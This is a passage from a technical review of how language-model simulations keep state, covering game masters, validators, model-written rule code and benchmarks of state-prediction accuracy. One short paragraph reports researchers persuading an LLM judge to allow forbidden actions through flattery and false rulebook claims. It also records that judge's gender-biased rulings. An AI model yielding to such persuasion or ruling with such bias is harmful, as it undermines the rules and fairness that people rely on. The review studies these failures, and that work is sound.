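*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public online society that has hosted tens of thousands of language-model agents since August 2025. Before an action takes effect, code checks the agent's physical condition, inventory, market position and access rights. These checks use the current state, because a purchase that was possible when the agent planned it may be impossible by the time the agent acts.

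In the society's job market, code uses people's education, housing and possessions to determine who may apply for a job. The designers left the choice among eligible applicants to a language model playing the mayor, which reads their applications. The mayor can choose badly, but cannot appoint anyone who fails the coded requirements.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) uses a coded market server for six firms in a coffee supply chain. The agents trade through commands such as "accept_offer", so no one has to infer from prose whether a sale took place. They can also send each other free-form messages, but these are not binding. When two firms act in the same simulated minute, the server applies their actions in a seeded random order, so the rule favours neither firm if both try to buy the last of a seller's stock.

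### Tests, replays and long runs

According to Feng and colleagues, a coded world is practical because developers can test it, track its versions and deploy it like other software. For example, the engine of *FM-Bench* (2026), a management benchmark with competing agents, has 284 automated tests, and each result file records the exact version of the code, the parameters and the scoring rules. With scripted players in place of language models, the engine simulates 20 years in 76 seconds on one processor core, so a developer can try out a rule change many times without paying for model calls.

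A prose game master is harder to hold constant than coded rules. If the provider updates the model, its rulings on bribery may change even though nobody has edited the simulation, whereas a change to a coded rule appears as a changed line in the code.

The engine in *FM-Bench* also computes each random number from the kind of event, the entity involved and the day. An extra action by one agent therefore doesn't change the random numbers used for everyone else, as it would if the engine took them in order from one shared list. This makes it easier to compare two runs that differ only in one agent's model.

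Keeping state and rules explicit also makes debugging easier. If Bob has 20 coins when he should have 14, a researcher using Simulation Streams can search the output for the first wrong value and see which operator assigned it. In a prose simulation, the researcher would have to reread the story and decide which sentence should have mentioned the payment.

Li and colleagues list exact reproducibility among the benefits of running transitions as code. This covers only the rules, because the agents may still choose differently in every run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes the usual solution for agent software. The program records each model reply, and a replay reads those records instead of calling the model again. The replay reproduces the original run exactly, and if it departs from the log, the program reports the first event that didn't match. In *FM-Bench*, several 20-year runs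 stopped because a provider had an outage or the researchers' credit ran out, and they resumed from the log without losing a completed turn.

Recorded replies are less useful for finding out what would have happened under another rule. Suppose a researcher adds a tax to the village and replays the old log. Once the tax changes somebody's balance, the choices recorded after that point were made in a situation that no longer exists. The researcher has to call the models again from there, probably several times, to separate the effect of the tax from ordinary variation in their choices.

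The argument for code becomes stronger as runs get longer. If a game master makes a lasting error with probability *p* at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of *n* steps without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of having no lasting errors. At 0.4%, which the perfect score in the game of catch could not rule out, the chance is under 2%. A correct formula for the bread sale, executed in code, does not become more likely to produce an error as the run gets longer.

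Sunehag and Leibo say that their framework can keep a simulation consistent for thousands of iterations, although the runs they report in detail last 25 or 250 steps. In the more recent CoffeeBench, each firm takes hundreds to thousands of actions over 90 simulated days. The server keeps exact accounts throughout, but the agents' memories are still text. When an agent's history reaches 85% of its million-token limit, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. The agent may then forget a promise or misremember a debt. It can look up the debt with a command, but the ledger does not record promises made in messages.

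## The case for letting the model propose changes and code check them

In the third view, a language model proposes each state change, and the change takes effect only if a code validator accepts it. If the validator rejects the four edits that make up the bread sale, the sale has not happened, even if the model describes it convincingly.

When the model proposes changes and code checks them, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for every action. If Bob offers to mend Alice's roof in return for bread, a coded market may have no rule for the deal, but the model can still propose to move the loaves, and code can check that Alice has them. But the code checks only for the faults its designer thought of.

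### The world as a tree of files

Orchestrated Reality (Huang et al., June 2026) is a framework for text-based games with one human player. It stores the world as a tree of files in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Each town, character, quest and faction has its own file, and a schema defines the file's required fields and the type of value each field holds. In one example, the player arrives at the north gate of the town of Stone Ford at 08:30 on day 1. The town's file lists its entrances, its alert level and a law about weapons in the town hall.

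The formal model of such a world is

M = (S, A, Ω, O, F, ρ₀)

S is the set of possible file trees, A the set of actions, Ω the set of things the player might observe, and ρ₀ the distribution from which the starting state is drawn. O is the observation function and F is the transition rule, and both can involve chance. These six parts form a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the whole state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

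Actions are "parameterized", meaning each is a pair (k, xₖ), where k is a kind of intent from a fixed list, such as move, speak, give or inspect, and xₖ holds the details in named fields. To give somebody bread, for instance, an agent must specify the item, the amount and the recipient.

Because of the Markov property, the files have to contain everything that later turns will need. In an ordinary chatbot game, anything in the transcript may affect what happens next. Here, code gives the model a packet of records at each turn, covering the player, the scene, the characters present, and a few others that the code ranks as relevant. A promise from last week reaches the model only if an earlier edit saved it and the ranking selects it.

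### Plan, Diff, Validate, Apply

Each turn has four stages, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with a player who walks from the town square into a tavern.

In the Plan stage, code collects the part of the state that matters for this turn. Here it takes the player's location and the records of a barkeep and a guard who are near enough to notice.

In the Diff stage, the model receives this material and returns prose for the player and a list of edits in one reply. The prose describes a heavy oak door, the smell of ale, and Milo the barkeep looking up from a glass. The list in this case has a single edit, which sets player.position to rusty_anchor_tavern and names the player as the actor.

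In the Validate stage, code tests each edit δ against the condition

Valid(δ) = SchemaOK(δ) ∧ PermOK(δ, c) ∧ RuleOK(δ, R)

where ∧ means "and". The schema check asks whether the field exists and the new value is of the right kind. The permission check compares the edit with c, the parts of the state that this actor may change. The rule check applies the game's rules, R. The tavern edit passes all three, because position is a real field, players may change their own position, and nobody needs a skill test to enter a public tavern.

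In the Apply stage, code writes the accepted edits to the files and computes a hash to identify the new state. It logs the edits with the hashes of the state before and after, so a developer can trace every change in the world to a particular turn.

The permission check catches a fault that the other two could miss. Lowering Alice's balance from 10 coins to 4 may be a legal change, but Bob's agent shouldn't be able to make it. Orchestrated Reality therefore denies every write that a component's contract doesn't explicitly allow. In a village economy, a sale has to change both the buyer's and the seller's balances, so a component allowed to change both would have to propose it.

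The formula also handles exchanges badly, because it tests each edit separately. Suppose Bob has only 4 coins when Alice sells him three loaves for 6. The edit that charges Bob fails the rule check because it would leave him with minus 2 coins, but the other three edits pass. The formula for the Apply stage carries out every valid edit, so Alice would receive 6 coins and Bob would get the bread, but Bob would still have his 4 coins. Huang and colleagues specify that nothing takes effect if a write to disk fails, but that rule doesn't cover rejected edits. Accepting or rejecting all four edits together would fix the problem. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system that validates AI-generated workflows, groups changes to several records into one batch for this purpose.

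The validator also cannot check whether the model interpreted the player's input correctly. In the implementation, code has no separate record of the intended action and infers it from the model's proposed edits. If the player typed "I peer into the tavern from the doorway" and the model proposed moving inside, the move would pass all three checks. The model also writes its prose before the checks run, so when code rejects a change, the system must replace the prose that describes it. No code checks the prose itself, and in one session the model kept changing which of a character's hands was missing a finger.

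### Evidence from Orchestrated Reality

The evidence so far shows that the framework runs, but not that it works better than a simpler design. About five people tried it informally over three months. Huang and colleagues then searched its logs for episodes that illustrate its mechanisms and found 15. Nine concern the use of several specialised agents, five concern memory, and one concerns the validated edits at the centre of the design. In one of the memory episodes, a named character or object reappeared sixteen turns after it was introduced. Because the episodes were chosen as illustrations, they can't be used to estimate how often the system fails.

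They also ran a pilot experiment on three versions of the game: a model alone, the same model with the JSON state in its prompt, and the full system. Another language model scored the results. The tests covered one to three scenes of a few turns each, with one run per version, and the scores varied so much that the researchers reported no effect size. Their measure of memory also did not distinguish recalling a fact from merely not contradicting it.

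A planned larger study with human players will compare the full system only with a chatbot that has no stored state. If players prefer the full system, the reason could be its memory or its specialised agents rather than validation. Including the pilot's middle version would help separate these explanations, because it supplies the stored facts without the rest of the system.

### Function calls in a game of Labyrinth

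Function calling is an earlier way to get structured proposals from a model. The designer gives the model a list of functions with descriptions, and the model can answer with a function's name and the values to pass to it. Ordinary code then runs the function and returns the result. Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024) used this method in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* to build a game master for a tabletop game based on the 1986 film *Labyrinth*.

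The game master has fourteen functions. One of them, activate_test, rolls dice when a character tries something that might fail. If a character trait helps, it rolls two dice and keeps the higher, and if a flaw gets in the way, it keeps the lower. The other thirteen change the stored state. They add and remove items, traits and flaws, create characters and objects, let players use things, draw from the game's random tables, and start or end scenes of urgent action.

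In one example, a player who owns a "Super Strength potion" tries to drink a "Super Speed potion". The model calls use_item, but the call fails because the code finds no such potion in the inventory. This protection has gaps. The description of add_item mentions no check on where a new item comes from, so a player who first persuaded the model to call that function could then drink the potion within the rules. The model also sets the difficulty of each dice roll, so the odds may be unfair even though the code rolls the dice fairly. The model has even more freedom in Bicking's Intra, where it receives a dice roll but may ignore it for the sake of the plot.

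Song and colleagues compared six versions of the game master on 24 scenes, with GPT-4 playing both the game master and the players. Seven people rated the responses from 1 to 5 for consistency (agreement with the story and the stored state) and reliability (following the rules and refusing invalid actions). The researchers also ran 30 short tests to measure how often three of the versions produced exactly the right state.

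| Version | Consistency | Reliability | Interest | Correct states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice and state functions | 4.39 | 3.95 | 3.77 | 42% |
| Dice function only | 3.98 | 3.65 | 3.40 | – |
| State functions only | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.44 | 46% |
| Stored state that never changes | 3.42 | 3.36 | 2.80 | – |
| Stored state that GPT-4 rewrites | 3.70 | 3.63 | 2.94 | 27% |
| No functions, state shown only at the start | 3.69 | 3.86 | 3.36 | – |

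The version with all the functions came first on every rating, but much of its advantage in consistency seems to come from the dice function. Without it, the players and the game master often waited for each other to roll, and the game stopped. The version with only state functions scored slightly lower on consistency than the version with none, because the model called them too often and introduced new events before settling the previous ones. On reliability, the full version was not significantly better than the last version in the table (p = 0.74). The latter tended to state the rules explicitly and correct players, which may have made it look strict whether or not it was right.

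The tests of the stored state are more informative about bookkeeping. State functions did better than letting GPT-4 rewrite the state, but even the best version was wrong more than half the time. A function that removes a potion correctly is useless if the model forgets to call it. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the distinction between whether a function works and whether the model calls it still matters. *Setting the DC*, a 2025 simulator of Dungeons & Dragons combat, scores models separately on how they use functions, whether they fill in the right values, and how well they track the state.

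Players' complaints have also pushed designers towards having models call functions. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes ChatRPG, a game whose first version relied on one long prompt. Many of the eight people who tried it noticed that details such as the number of enemies or items changed during play. The game master sometimes failed to account for an item a player had just picked up. The second version has a Narrator, which calls functions for wounds, healing and battles, and an Archivist, which reads the Narrator's prose and updates the records of places and characters. These records still depend on what a model extracts from a story, as records did in the 2023 version of Concordia.

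### A language with few words

The designs so far let a model propose changes to the state. In *Real-Time World Crafting*, Drake and Dong (2025) let it propose new rules, but only in a small language they designed for their game, Latent Space. Ordinary code written by a model during play could crash the game or create a security risk, but their JSON-based language can express only operations the game engine already supports.

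In the game's Battle Mode, players invent spells. One player's "controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call" becomes a list of components: a projectile with radius 2, speed 15 and no gravity, the wind element, a steering control, and a button that teleports the caster. In Alchemy Mode, players invent materials that spread across a grid. For "a cloudy gas that diffuses randomly", the model writes a rule that picks a random direction and swaps the gas with the neighbouring cell if that cell contains air.

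A rule made only of "swap" instructions can move the gas around but cannot create more of it, however badly the model arranges them. The designer of a village economy could similarly provide a "transfer" instruction instead of separate instructions for adding and subtracting coins. The model could still transfer the wrong amount, but it could not pay Alice without taking the coins from someone else.

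Before a rule takes effect, a validator checks that the JSON is well formed, that the components exist, and that the numbers are within the allowed ranges. It removes stray text and fills in missing values with defaults. If the result is still unusable, the spell fizzles. These repairs suit a game about magic, but in a ledger, a default price could turn an incomplete proposal into a sale nobody agreed to.

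Drake and Dong tested four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and the small Gemma 3 4B. At least 96% of spells were usable in every condition. For the grid rules, which depend on the order of instructions, the rate ranged from 76% to 100% when the prompt had no examples and from 94% to 100% when it had at least one. A spell or grid rule counted as usable if it ran, even if the validator had repaired it or it didn't do what the player wanted.

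In another experiment, which addressed that question more directly, a model wrote descriptions of 30 randomly generated spells, and a model then tried to rebuild each spell from its description. Technical descriptions led to closer copies than narrative ones, which is a drawback for a game that invites players to write imaginatively. In a pilot with six people, the median rating for how well the game captured their ideas was 4 out of 5, but some had trouble working out what it could do. Drake and Dong conclude that the designer still has plenty to write, but that the work moves from individual spells to the language that describes them.

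A restricted language can also hide a model's bias. Spendlove and Kline (2026), in *An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation*, had a model decide the damage in each fight by choosing one of five words, from NONE to FATAL. Code converted the word into a share of the fighter's health. In their tests, the player never dealt zero damage and never received more than MEDIUM, even against a strong enemy, although the prompt had not asked for this. Swapping a small knife for a dragon-slaying sword did not have the expected effect. A validator would have accepted each result because it was an allowed word, and the bias shows only across many fights.

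### After a rejection

A validator that rejects too much can make a simulation unresponsive. Some rejections result from trivial mismatches, like the turtle's nickname in the first section, which the code did not recognise. Intra's engine tries to repair these. If the model writes "The Quiet Plaza" where the code requires The_Quiet_Plaza, the engine looks up the correct name and enters it in the history, so the model has a correct example to follow next time. Bicking also has a model first rewrite the player's input as an attempt. "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement" becomes an attempt to provoke one, which the game can then resolve without letting the player dictate the outcome.

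A stricter solution is to offer the model only legal choices. In *DungeonBench* (2026), a benchmark for Dungeons & Dragons combat, code lists every legal option for the current decision, and the model must return the identifier of one of them. This removes almost all grounds for rejection, but it also gives up the main benefit of the third view, because nobody can offer to mend a roof unless the designer has listed that option.

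A story can get stuck even when every accepted change is legal. In the Little Red Riding Hood platform from the first section, a player who kills the wolf too early can block events the ending requires. Clerc and colleagues compared three game masters that shared the same stored facts and precondition test. They ran 100 sessions with each, using GPT-5 mini as the player. The basic version reached the ending in 52% of sessions. A second version, which searches for a sequence of new events whenever no operation is possible, reached it in 80%. But it applied a smaller share of the player's proposals unchanged, and the player agency score fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

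The third version let the other characters act on their own. It scored highest for player agency, at 0.68, but only 0.04 out of 1 for following the author's plot, partly because the measure counts every newly generated event as a departure. Every version used the same precondition test, so the test cannot explain these differences. A researcher who wants runs to finish, or to stay close to a protocol, has to design for that separately.

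### When a language model does the checking

Some systems have the structure of the third view but use a language model as the validator. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, built a game master for a simplified Dungeons & Dragons in which a second model, the Judge, approves or rejects everything players type. All nine experienced players who tried it had actions rejected, and six considered the rejections mostly legitimate.

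The Judge made mistakes that a coded rule would be unlikely to make. It refused to let a female character explore alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do so. It also ruled that arrows cannot hit ghosts. When the researchers tried to talk it into allowing forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from two squares away, it usually refused, but the success of flattery, false claims about the rulebook and other tactics varied between models. Such arguments would not affect code that compares the distance with the character's reach. *Mnemosyne* applies this principle to its own proposals. Its coded checks can use a model's explanation as evidence, but the explanation cannot authorize a change.

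Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, go further and have a language model maintain the state as well. Their system, StateGen, comes from PayPal and produces practice conversations for training customer-service agents. One model plays the customer, another is the agent, and a third imitates the company's software tools. A fourth, the state manager, keeps a structured record of accounts and transactions. After the agent makes a tool call aₜ and receives the response rₜ, the record changes according to

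Sₜ = LLM(Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, rₜ)

Under the system's "backend is truth" rule, the record may contain only facts that were there at the start or that a tool call with write authority created. The rule resembles the permission check in Orchestrated Reality, but it is an instruction in the state manager's prompt, and no code tests the updates against it. Code does check the starting scenarios, for example to make sure that a customer who disputes a charge has a transaction to dispute.

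Khedar and colleagues write that their design eliminates the most common kind of tool hallucination "by construction", and they support this with an average score of 9.66 out of 10 over 49,331 conversations. A language model gave the scores after reading each transcript and the expected final state, and the researchers have not calibrated these scores against human ratings. The score measures whether the agent invented tool calls, parameters or results. If the state manager failed to charge Bob and the agent correctly reported the balance it received, the agent could still score 10.

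An average also does not show how many conversations contained an error. If every flawed conversation scored 1 and all the others scored 10, an average of 9.66 would mean that about 4% were flawed. If the flawed ones scored 7 instead, about 11% would be flawed. Two sets of customer-relations conversations had lower averages, 8.62 across 12,224 conversations and 7.93 across 3,143. The evaluation also included no comparison run without the state manager, so the high score may be due more to the agent than to the record.

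Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the state manager is "still an LLM, not a database", even though they run it at temperature 0. They expect the most trouble with changes that the system has to partly undo and with transactions that change several records, such as the bread sale, which changes both Alice's record and Bob's. They are now investigating ordinary code for structured updates of this kind.

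## The case for having the model write the rules as code

A language model can also write a simulation's rules once, as a program that an ordinary interpreter then runs. This fourth view is appealing because a designer would not have to choose between a game master that can handle almost anything and rules that somebody must write by hand. A model trained on text about bakeries, tolls and auctions can draft rules for all three. AI Alchemy, one of the *Web World Models* demonstrations, already works this way for single reactions.

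### WorldCoder

Tang and colleagues built WorldCoder for an agent that arrives in an unfamiliar environment and has to work out its rules. Earlier researchers had learned such rules as programs in special-purpose languages, whereas WorldCoder writes ordinary Python. The state is a set of objects, each with a name, a position and further fields, such as whether a door is locked. The system then works in a loop:

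1. The agent acts at random for at least ten steps and records each transition: the state, the action, the next state and any reward.
2. GPT-4 reads a sample of these records and writes two Python functions, one for the next state and one for the reward.
3. Code runs both functions on every record collected so far.
4. If a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives its program together with the records that contradict it, and repairs the code.
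5. A planner searches the finished program for a route to the goal. The agent tries the route in the real environment, and any surprise becomes a new test.

The transition function T̂ passes only if T̂(s, a) = s' for every recorded state s, action a and next state s'. If the only record is the sale of three loaves for 6 coins, a function that always transfers 6 coins would pass. Once the agent sees one loaf sell for 2 coins, that function fails, and the model has to replace the constant with the agreed price.

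Many programs fit a small set of records, so WorldCoder adds a second condition, which Tang and colleagues call optimism. The program must also imply that some sequence of actions earns a reward. An agent told to open a door may at first assume that touching the key earns a reward, which is false but leads the agent to the key.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the system had a working program after 50 actions. Writing it took about 400,000 tokens, or $15, and the agent could then play without further model calls. An agent that asked the model to reason before every move solved only 15% of the basic levels. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the program grew to more than 250 lines as the agent learned more rules, such as that it could not take things out of a closed container.

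GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban from its training data, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether the system could learn something new, they added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the system wrote that rule into its program too.

### Rules from recorded interactions

WorldCoder needs an environment to experiment in. In October 2026, Long and colleagues described Trace2Env, a framework for systems that nobody can run any more but whose logs survive. A model reads each logged action and response and notes what changed. It then settles on a common list of actions and state variables, and proposes rules with conditions and effects. If the same action succeeded in one log and failed in another, the difference may reveal a missing precondition.

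The model then runs a falsification pass, acting as a sceptical reviewer and testing each rule against all the supplied transitions, including failures and near misses. A rule is supported only if it agrees with every transition for its action, its conditions refer only to declared variables and arguments, and at least one unambiguous transition shows the rule applying. The reviewer may not narrow a rule to a single observed command to make it pass. Only supported rules become executable, which left 17 of 23 candidates for ALFWorld but only 3 of 12 for a Linux terminal.

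The standard has a gap because it doesn't require any recorded failures for a rule about successful actions. A log of completed bread sales could support a rule for selling bread without showing what happens when the seller has no bread.

The result is a "worldbook" of rules, variables and recorded examples. It cannot run the world by itself, so at each step a model consults it and proposes a response and a list of state changes. If no rule applies, the model may change any variable that the worldbook declares changeable, and code checks the types and constraints, much as in the third view. When a proposal failed this check in the experiments, the code discarded the state changes but kept the model's text, so Bob could read that he had bought bread although the state recorded no sale. Long and colleagues also built a shortcut for rules with a ready-made response and a confidence of at least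 0.9, but no rule qualified, so a model seems to have handled every step.

To measure consistency over many turns, they let an agent solve tasks inside the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real environment.

| Environment | Simulator | Success in simulation | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Prompted model | 92.5% | 45% |
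| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld run, the agent typed "put", but the real environment accepts only "move". The prompted model returned a success message and continued the simulation as if the object had been placed. Trace2Env returned a message that nothing had happened, and the agent eventually asked for help and found the right command.

The rules may explain little of Trace2Env's advantage over the prompted model. Trace2Env had 40 successful ALFWorld runs to learn from and the prompted model had none, and the comparison included no version with the logs but without the rules. A separate test on the terminal compared different combinations of the worldbook's parts, with another model scoring predicted screens from 0 to 100. The score was 62.1 with only the lists of actions and variables, 60.7 with rules and notes added, 64.2 with recorded examples added, and 64.9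 with both added. The examples helped more than the rules, but this was a weak test of the rules because the terminal had so few executable ones.

### Generating a whole world

*IVIE* (Vaucher, Silveira and colleagues, 2026) has a model invent complete text adventures. The model first writes a theme and an objective, then lists the places, characters and items the objective needs. In the third stage it describes them and connects the places, and in the fourth it adds puzzles and blocked passages. Code checks the format at each stage. Once the places are connected, the code also searches the map to confirm that the player can reach every location, and tests whether the player can complete the objective. It repairs small faults, such as a path that runs only one way, and has the model redo any stage with a serious fault.

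The model writes the map and the conditions for unlocking passages, but not a full set of transition rules. During play, a model still interprets each action and proposes its effects. Even the puzzles had to stay simple, because the model kept producing circular dependencies when the researchers asked for chains in which solving one puzzle unlocked the next.

Eight people each played two generated worlds with four locations and one puzzle. All eight completed the world that the model had invented freely, but only four completed the one based on a favourite film. Two of the four failures happened in worlds that had passed every check even though a required item had no location. In the third, the model never had a character hand over an item, however often the player asked, and in the fourth, the researchers' quota of model calls ran out. In 3 of the 16 worlds, players got past a puzzle by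 typing something like "I solve the puzzle". No player got trapped in an unreachable place. The checks worked for the faults that the researchers had coded correctly, but the model still judged whether a puzzle had been solved.

### Compiling rules from a description

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (May 2026), Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues invented a two-player game called FLUX, described it in English, and had a model translate all its rules once into a Python simulator.

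The game starts with the row [2, 1, 3, 1, 2]. On each turn a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins when one number remains, and the Amplifier wins when the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and the Amplifier wins otherwise. The whole state is the row and the move count.

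An agent that trained for 30,000 games in this simulator won 79% of its games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which won 11%. The remaining 10% involved invalid moves. The result shows that the compiled game was good enough to train in, but it is weak evidence that the translation was correct. If the code had ended the game at a total of 20 instead of above 20, the agent would have trained and competed under the same wrong rule. Alaswad and colleagues report no separate test of the code against the description. The three opponents were also older models that had not trained in the simulator.

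### A rule the tests never reach

Code can reproduce every recorded transition and still lack a rule that matters. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed this with a small chess-like game. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the game's code from a description and 40 games of random moves, and the code passed if it matched every transition in those games. The description left out one rule, which gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves. That rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

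If a rule shows up in a share r of games, the chance that N independent games never show it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the chance that the rule never appears in a sample is 36%. Nine of 20 attempts produced a program that passed the test, each with a sample in which the rule never appeared. Planners using these programs scored 34.5% against a planner with the correct rules; evenly matched planners would each score about 50%. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and their planners scored 47.1%.

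The same arithmetic applies to a village. If a baker defaults on a debt one day in 200, then 100 recorded days have a 61% chance of containing no default. A program without a rule for defaults would fit those records perfectly, but agents who borrow heavily would soon default, which the program doesn't cover.

More data did not solve the problem. Aguilar Martín ran 120 further attempts with two model sizes and up to 200 games in the first batch, enough that the sample would very likely include a case of the rule. None of the programs included it. When the description stated the rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt. He concludes that these models translate rules they are given but do not infer missing ones. WorldCoder's teleporters are a partial counterexample, but a teleporter's effect is visible immediately after a move, whereas the piece-count rule appears only at the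 end of a rare long game.

Tests of transitions also miss errors in what agents see. In a version of noughts and crosses with partly hidden moves, the code handled the board perfectly but gave players the correct view only 2% of the time, because the description omitted the rule about hiding moves. A village program could settle every sale correctly but still show Bob the contents of Alice's purse.

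An invented village may have no records to test against, so the designer has to supply the rules in words. Models are good at translating such rules into code, but they may guess at anything the designer leaves out. When Aguilar Martín asked the model about the rules of Trike, an obscure board game, it said it did not reliably know them. When asked to code the game without being given the rules, it got them wrong in all five attempts.

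### Exact repetition and missing variables

Code repeats a mistake in a rule every time the rule runs. The faulty sale from the first section, which pays Alice without charging the buyer, would create 600 coins over 100 sales at 6 coins each. A language model ruling on each sale might omit the charge only occasionally. Repeating the simulation does not average out the coded error, so fifty runs can agree closely and all have the same inflated money supply.

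The rules are also limited by the variables in the state. Suppose Bob accepts an offer on Monday and refuses the same offer on Tuesday because Alice has insulted him, but the state has no variable for resentment. The two records have the same s and a but different values of s', so no function T̂ can match both. WorldCoder assumes that this never happens. A system that allows for chance, as *CASSANDRA* (2026) does, could learn that Bob refuses half the time, but it could not connect his refusals with the insult. In Trace2Env, the variables come from the logs. Three recorded sessions with an online shop produced four variables, and the rules could refer only to those.

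### Reading and repairing the code

The reply to these objections is that people can read, test and fix a wrong rule once it is in code. *Code World Model* (2026) draws this lesson from WorldCoder and its successors. For the chess-like game, adding one sentence to the description was enough to fix the problem. Trace2Env also links each rule to the log entries cited as evidence for it, so a reader can check whether they support it.

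Better tests can find some errors that random records miss. Aguilar Martín checked a model-written game of noughts and crosses in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. Most worlds have too many states to check them all, but testers can choose their cases more carefully. In a game he designed to defeat random testing, 2,000 random playthroughs missed an error, but replacing one of them with a competent player's exposed it. For a village, this suggests running the agents first and then checking the rules in the situations they reach.

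Reading the code is a better way to find wrong rules than missing ones. Someone who inspected the faulty chess program would have found only an ordinary draw, with no incorrect line about the 100-move limit. A reviewer needs a separate description of the correct rules to notice the omission.

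## How accurately language models compute state changes

Coded rules would matter much less if language models could reliably work out the result of every action, such as the four edits the game master has to make after the bread sale. Several research groups have measured how close models come to this by having a model predict the result of an action, running the same action in ordinary software, and comparing the two.

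Published scores range from 0% to more than 99%. Some models are better than others, but much of the spread comes from the model's input, what it has to predict and how strictly researchers score its predictions.

### GPT-4 in 31 text games

Wang and colleagues published the first test of this kind in 2024. Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks, such as mixing paint or getting bath water to the right temperature. A program followed a winning route through each game and, at each step, recorded the full state before and after every valid action.

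The researchers tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of these transitions, sampled to include many actions that had an effect and many that did not. GPT-4 received the true state and the action, usually with written rules for the game, and returned either the whole next state or only the changes. The table gives its best score in each category.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | When something changes | When nothing changes |
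|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Change the environment makes by itself | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% | 73.9% |

The score for predicting both kinds of change together is higher than the score for environmental changes alone because many actions set off no further change. Without written rules, GPT-4 got at most 24.4% of the environmental changes right. It handled most on/off properties well but made more mistakes with values that need arithmetic, such as temperatures. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it sometimes missed environmental changes that it got right when predicting them separately. Asking a game master about the two separately could therefore help.

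Four of the researchers also tried the task, on the five games where GPT-4 had done worst. They averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4, though this choice of games exaggerates the human advantage. The four had helped to build the test and still got one answer in five wrong, because matching a program's state exactly is harder than understanding what happened.

Models of that generation were more accurate in simpler worlds. In *Foundation Models as World Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) had models predict moves on a 5 by 5 grid for all 100 combinations of position and direction. The largest models applied the rules about edges correctly when the prompt stated them, but made errors near the edges when it did not. The models were worse at producing random outcomes. None spread 1,000 "random" positions evenly over the grid, and when told the odds of two answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave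 the more likely one too often. These biases are a separate reason to roll dice in code, as the *Labyrinth* game master does.

### Ten steps at 59.9%

Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator's errors accumulate. At 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten steps right is

0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one run in 170. The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that success on one step says nothing about success on the next, and that no later step repairs an error.

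The independence assumption is doubtful because GPT-4's errors clustered in particular games and properties. As an extreme case, suppose 59.9% of runs contained only steps that the model always gets right, and the rest contained only steps that it always gets wrong. The average accuracy would still be 59.9%, but 59.9% of runs would finish without an error. The estimate is too optimistic in one respect, because the test supplied the true state before each prediction. In a running simulation, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, and the experiment did not measure how well it does that.

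The 0.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast, but long runs still need very high accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a game master must be right 99.96% of the time to have a 90% chance of completing the 250 steps of Simulation Streams' market economy without a lasting error.

### With the full state and the tool's code

A game master can fail because it has forgotten the state or misunderstood the rules. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) tests models when neither should be a problem. The model receives the complete current state, a call to a software tool and the tool's source code. It then predicts the tool's reply and lists the changes to the state. Code applies those changes and compares the outcome with what the real tool produced. The reply and the state receive separate scores, and each has to match exactly.

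Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 samples from 167 simulated systems, such as a fund manager's records or a login service. When the tool should leave the state unchanged, the models were right 99% to 100% of the time. On the 300 samples where the state had to change, they got 10% to 23% of the states right. With reasoning switched on, the range was 19% to 25%.

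The overall scores, which reach 42%, look better only because a quarter of the samples involve no change. A program that always predicted no change would score 25%.

Accuracy falls as the number of changes grows, though not steadily. The researchers later built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes. The table gives the range of accuracy on both sets across the seven models, all run without reasoning.

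| Changes to the state | Original set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |

Liu and colleagues call this drop the state-change cliff. Accuracy recovers at seven changes because repetitive changes are easier to compute than a smaller number of different changes across several records. Liu and colleagues examined every original sample with seven or more changes that at least one model got right, and all of them were repetitive. For example, one tool call blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, and another overwrote the fields of a single booking with values given in the call.

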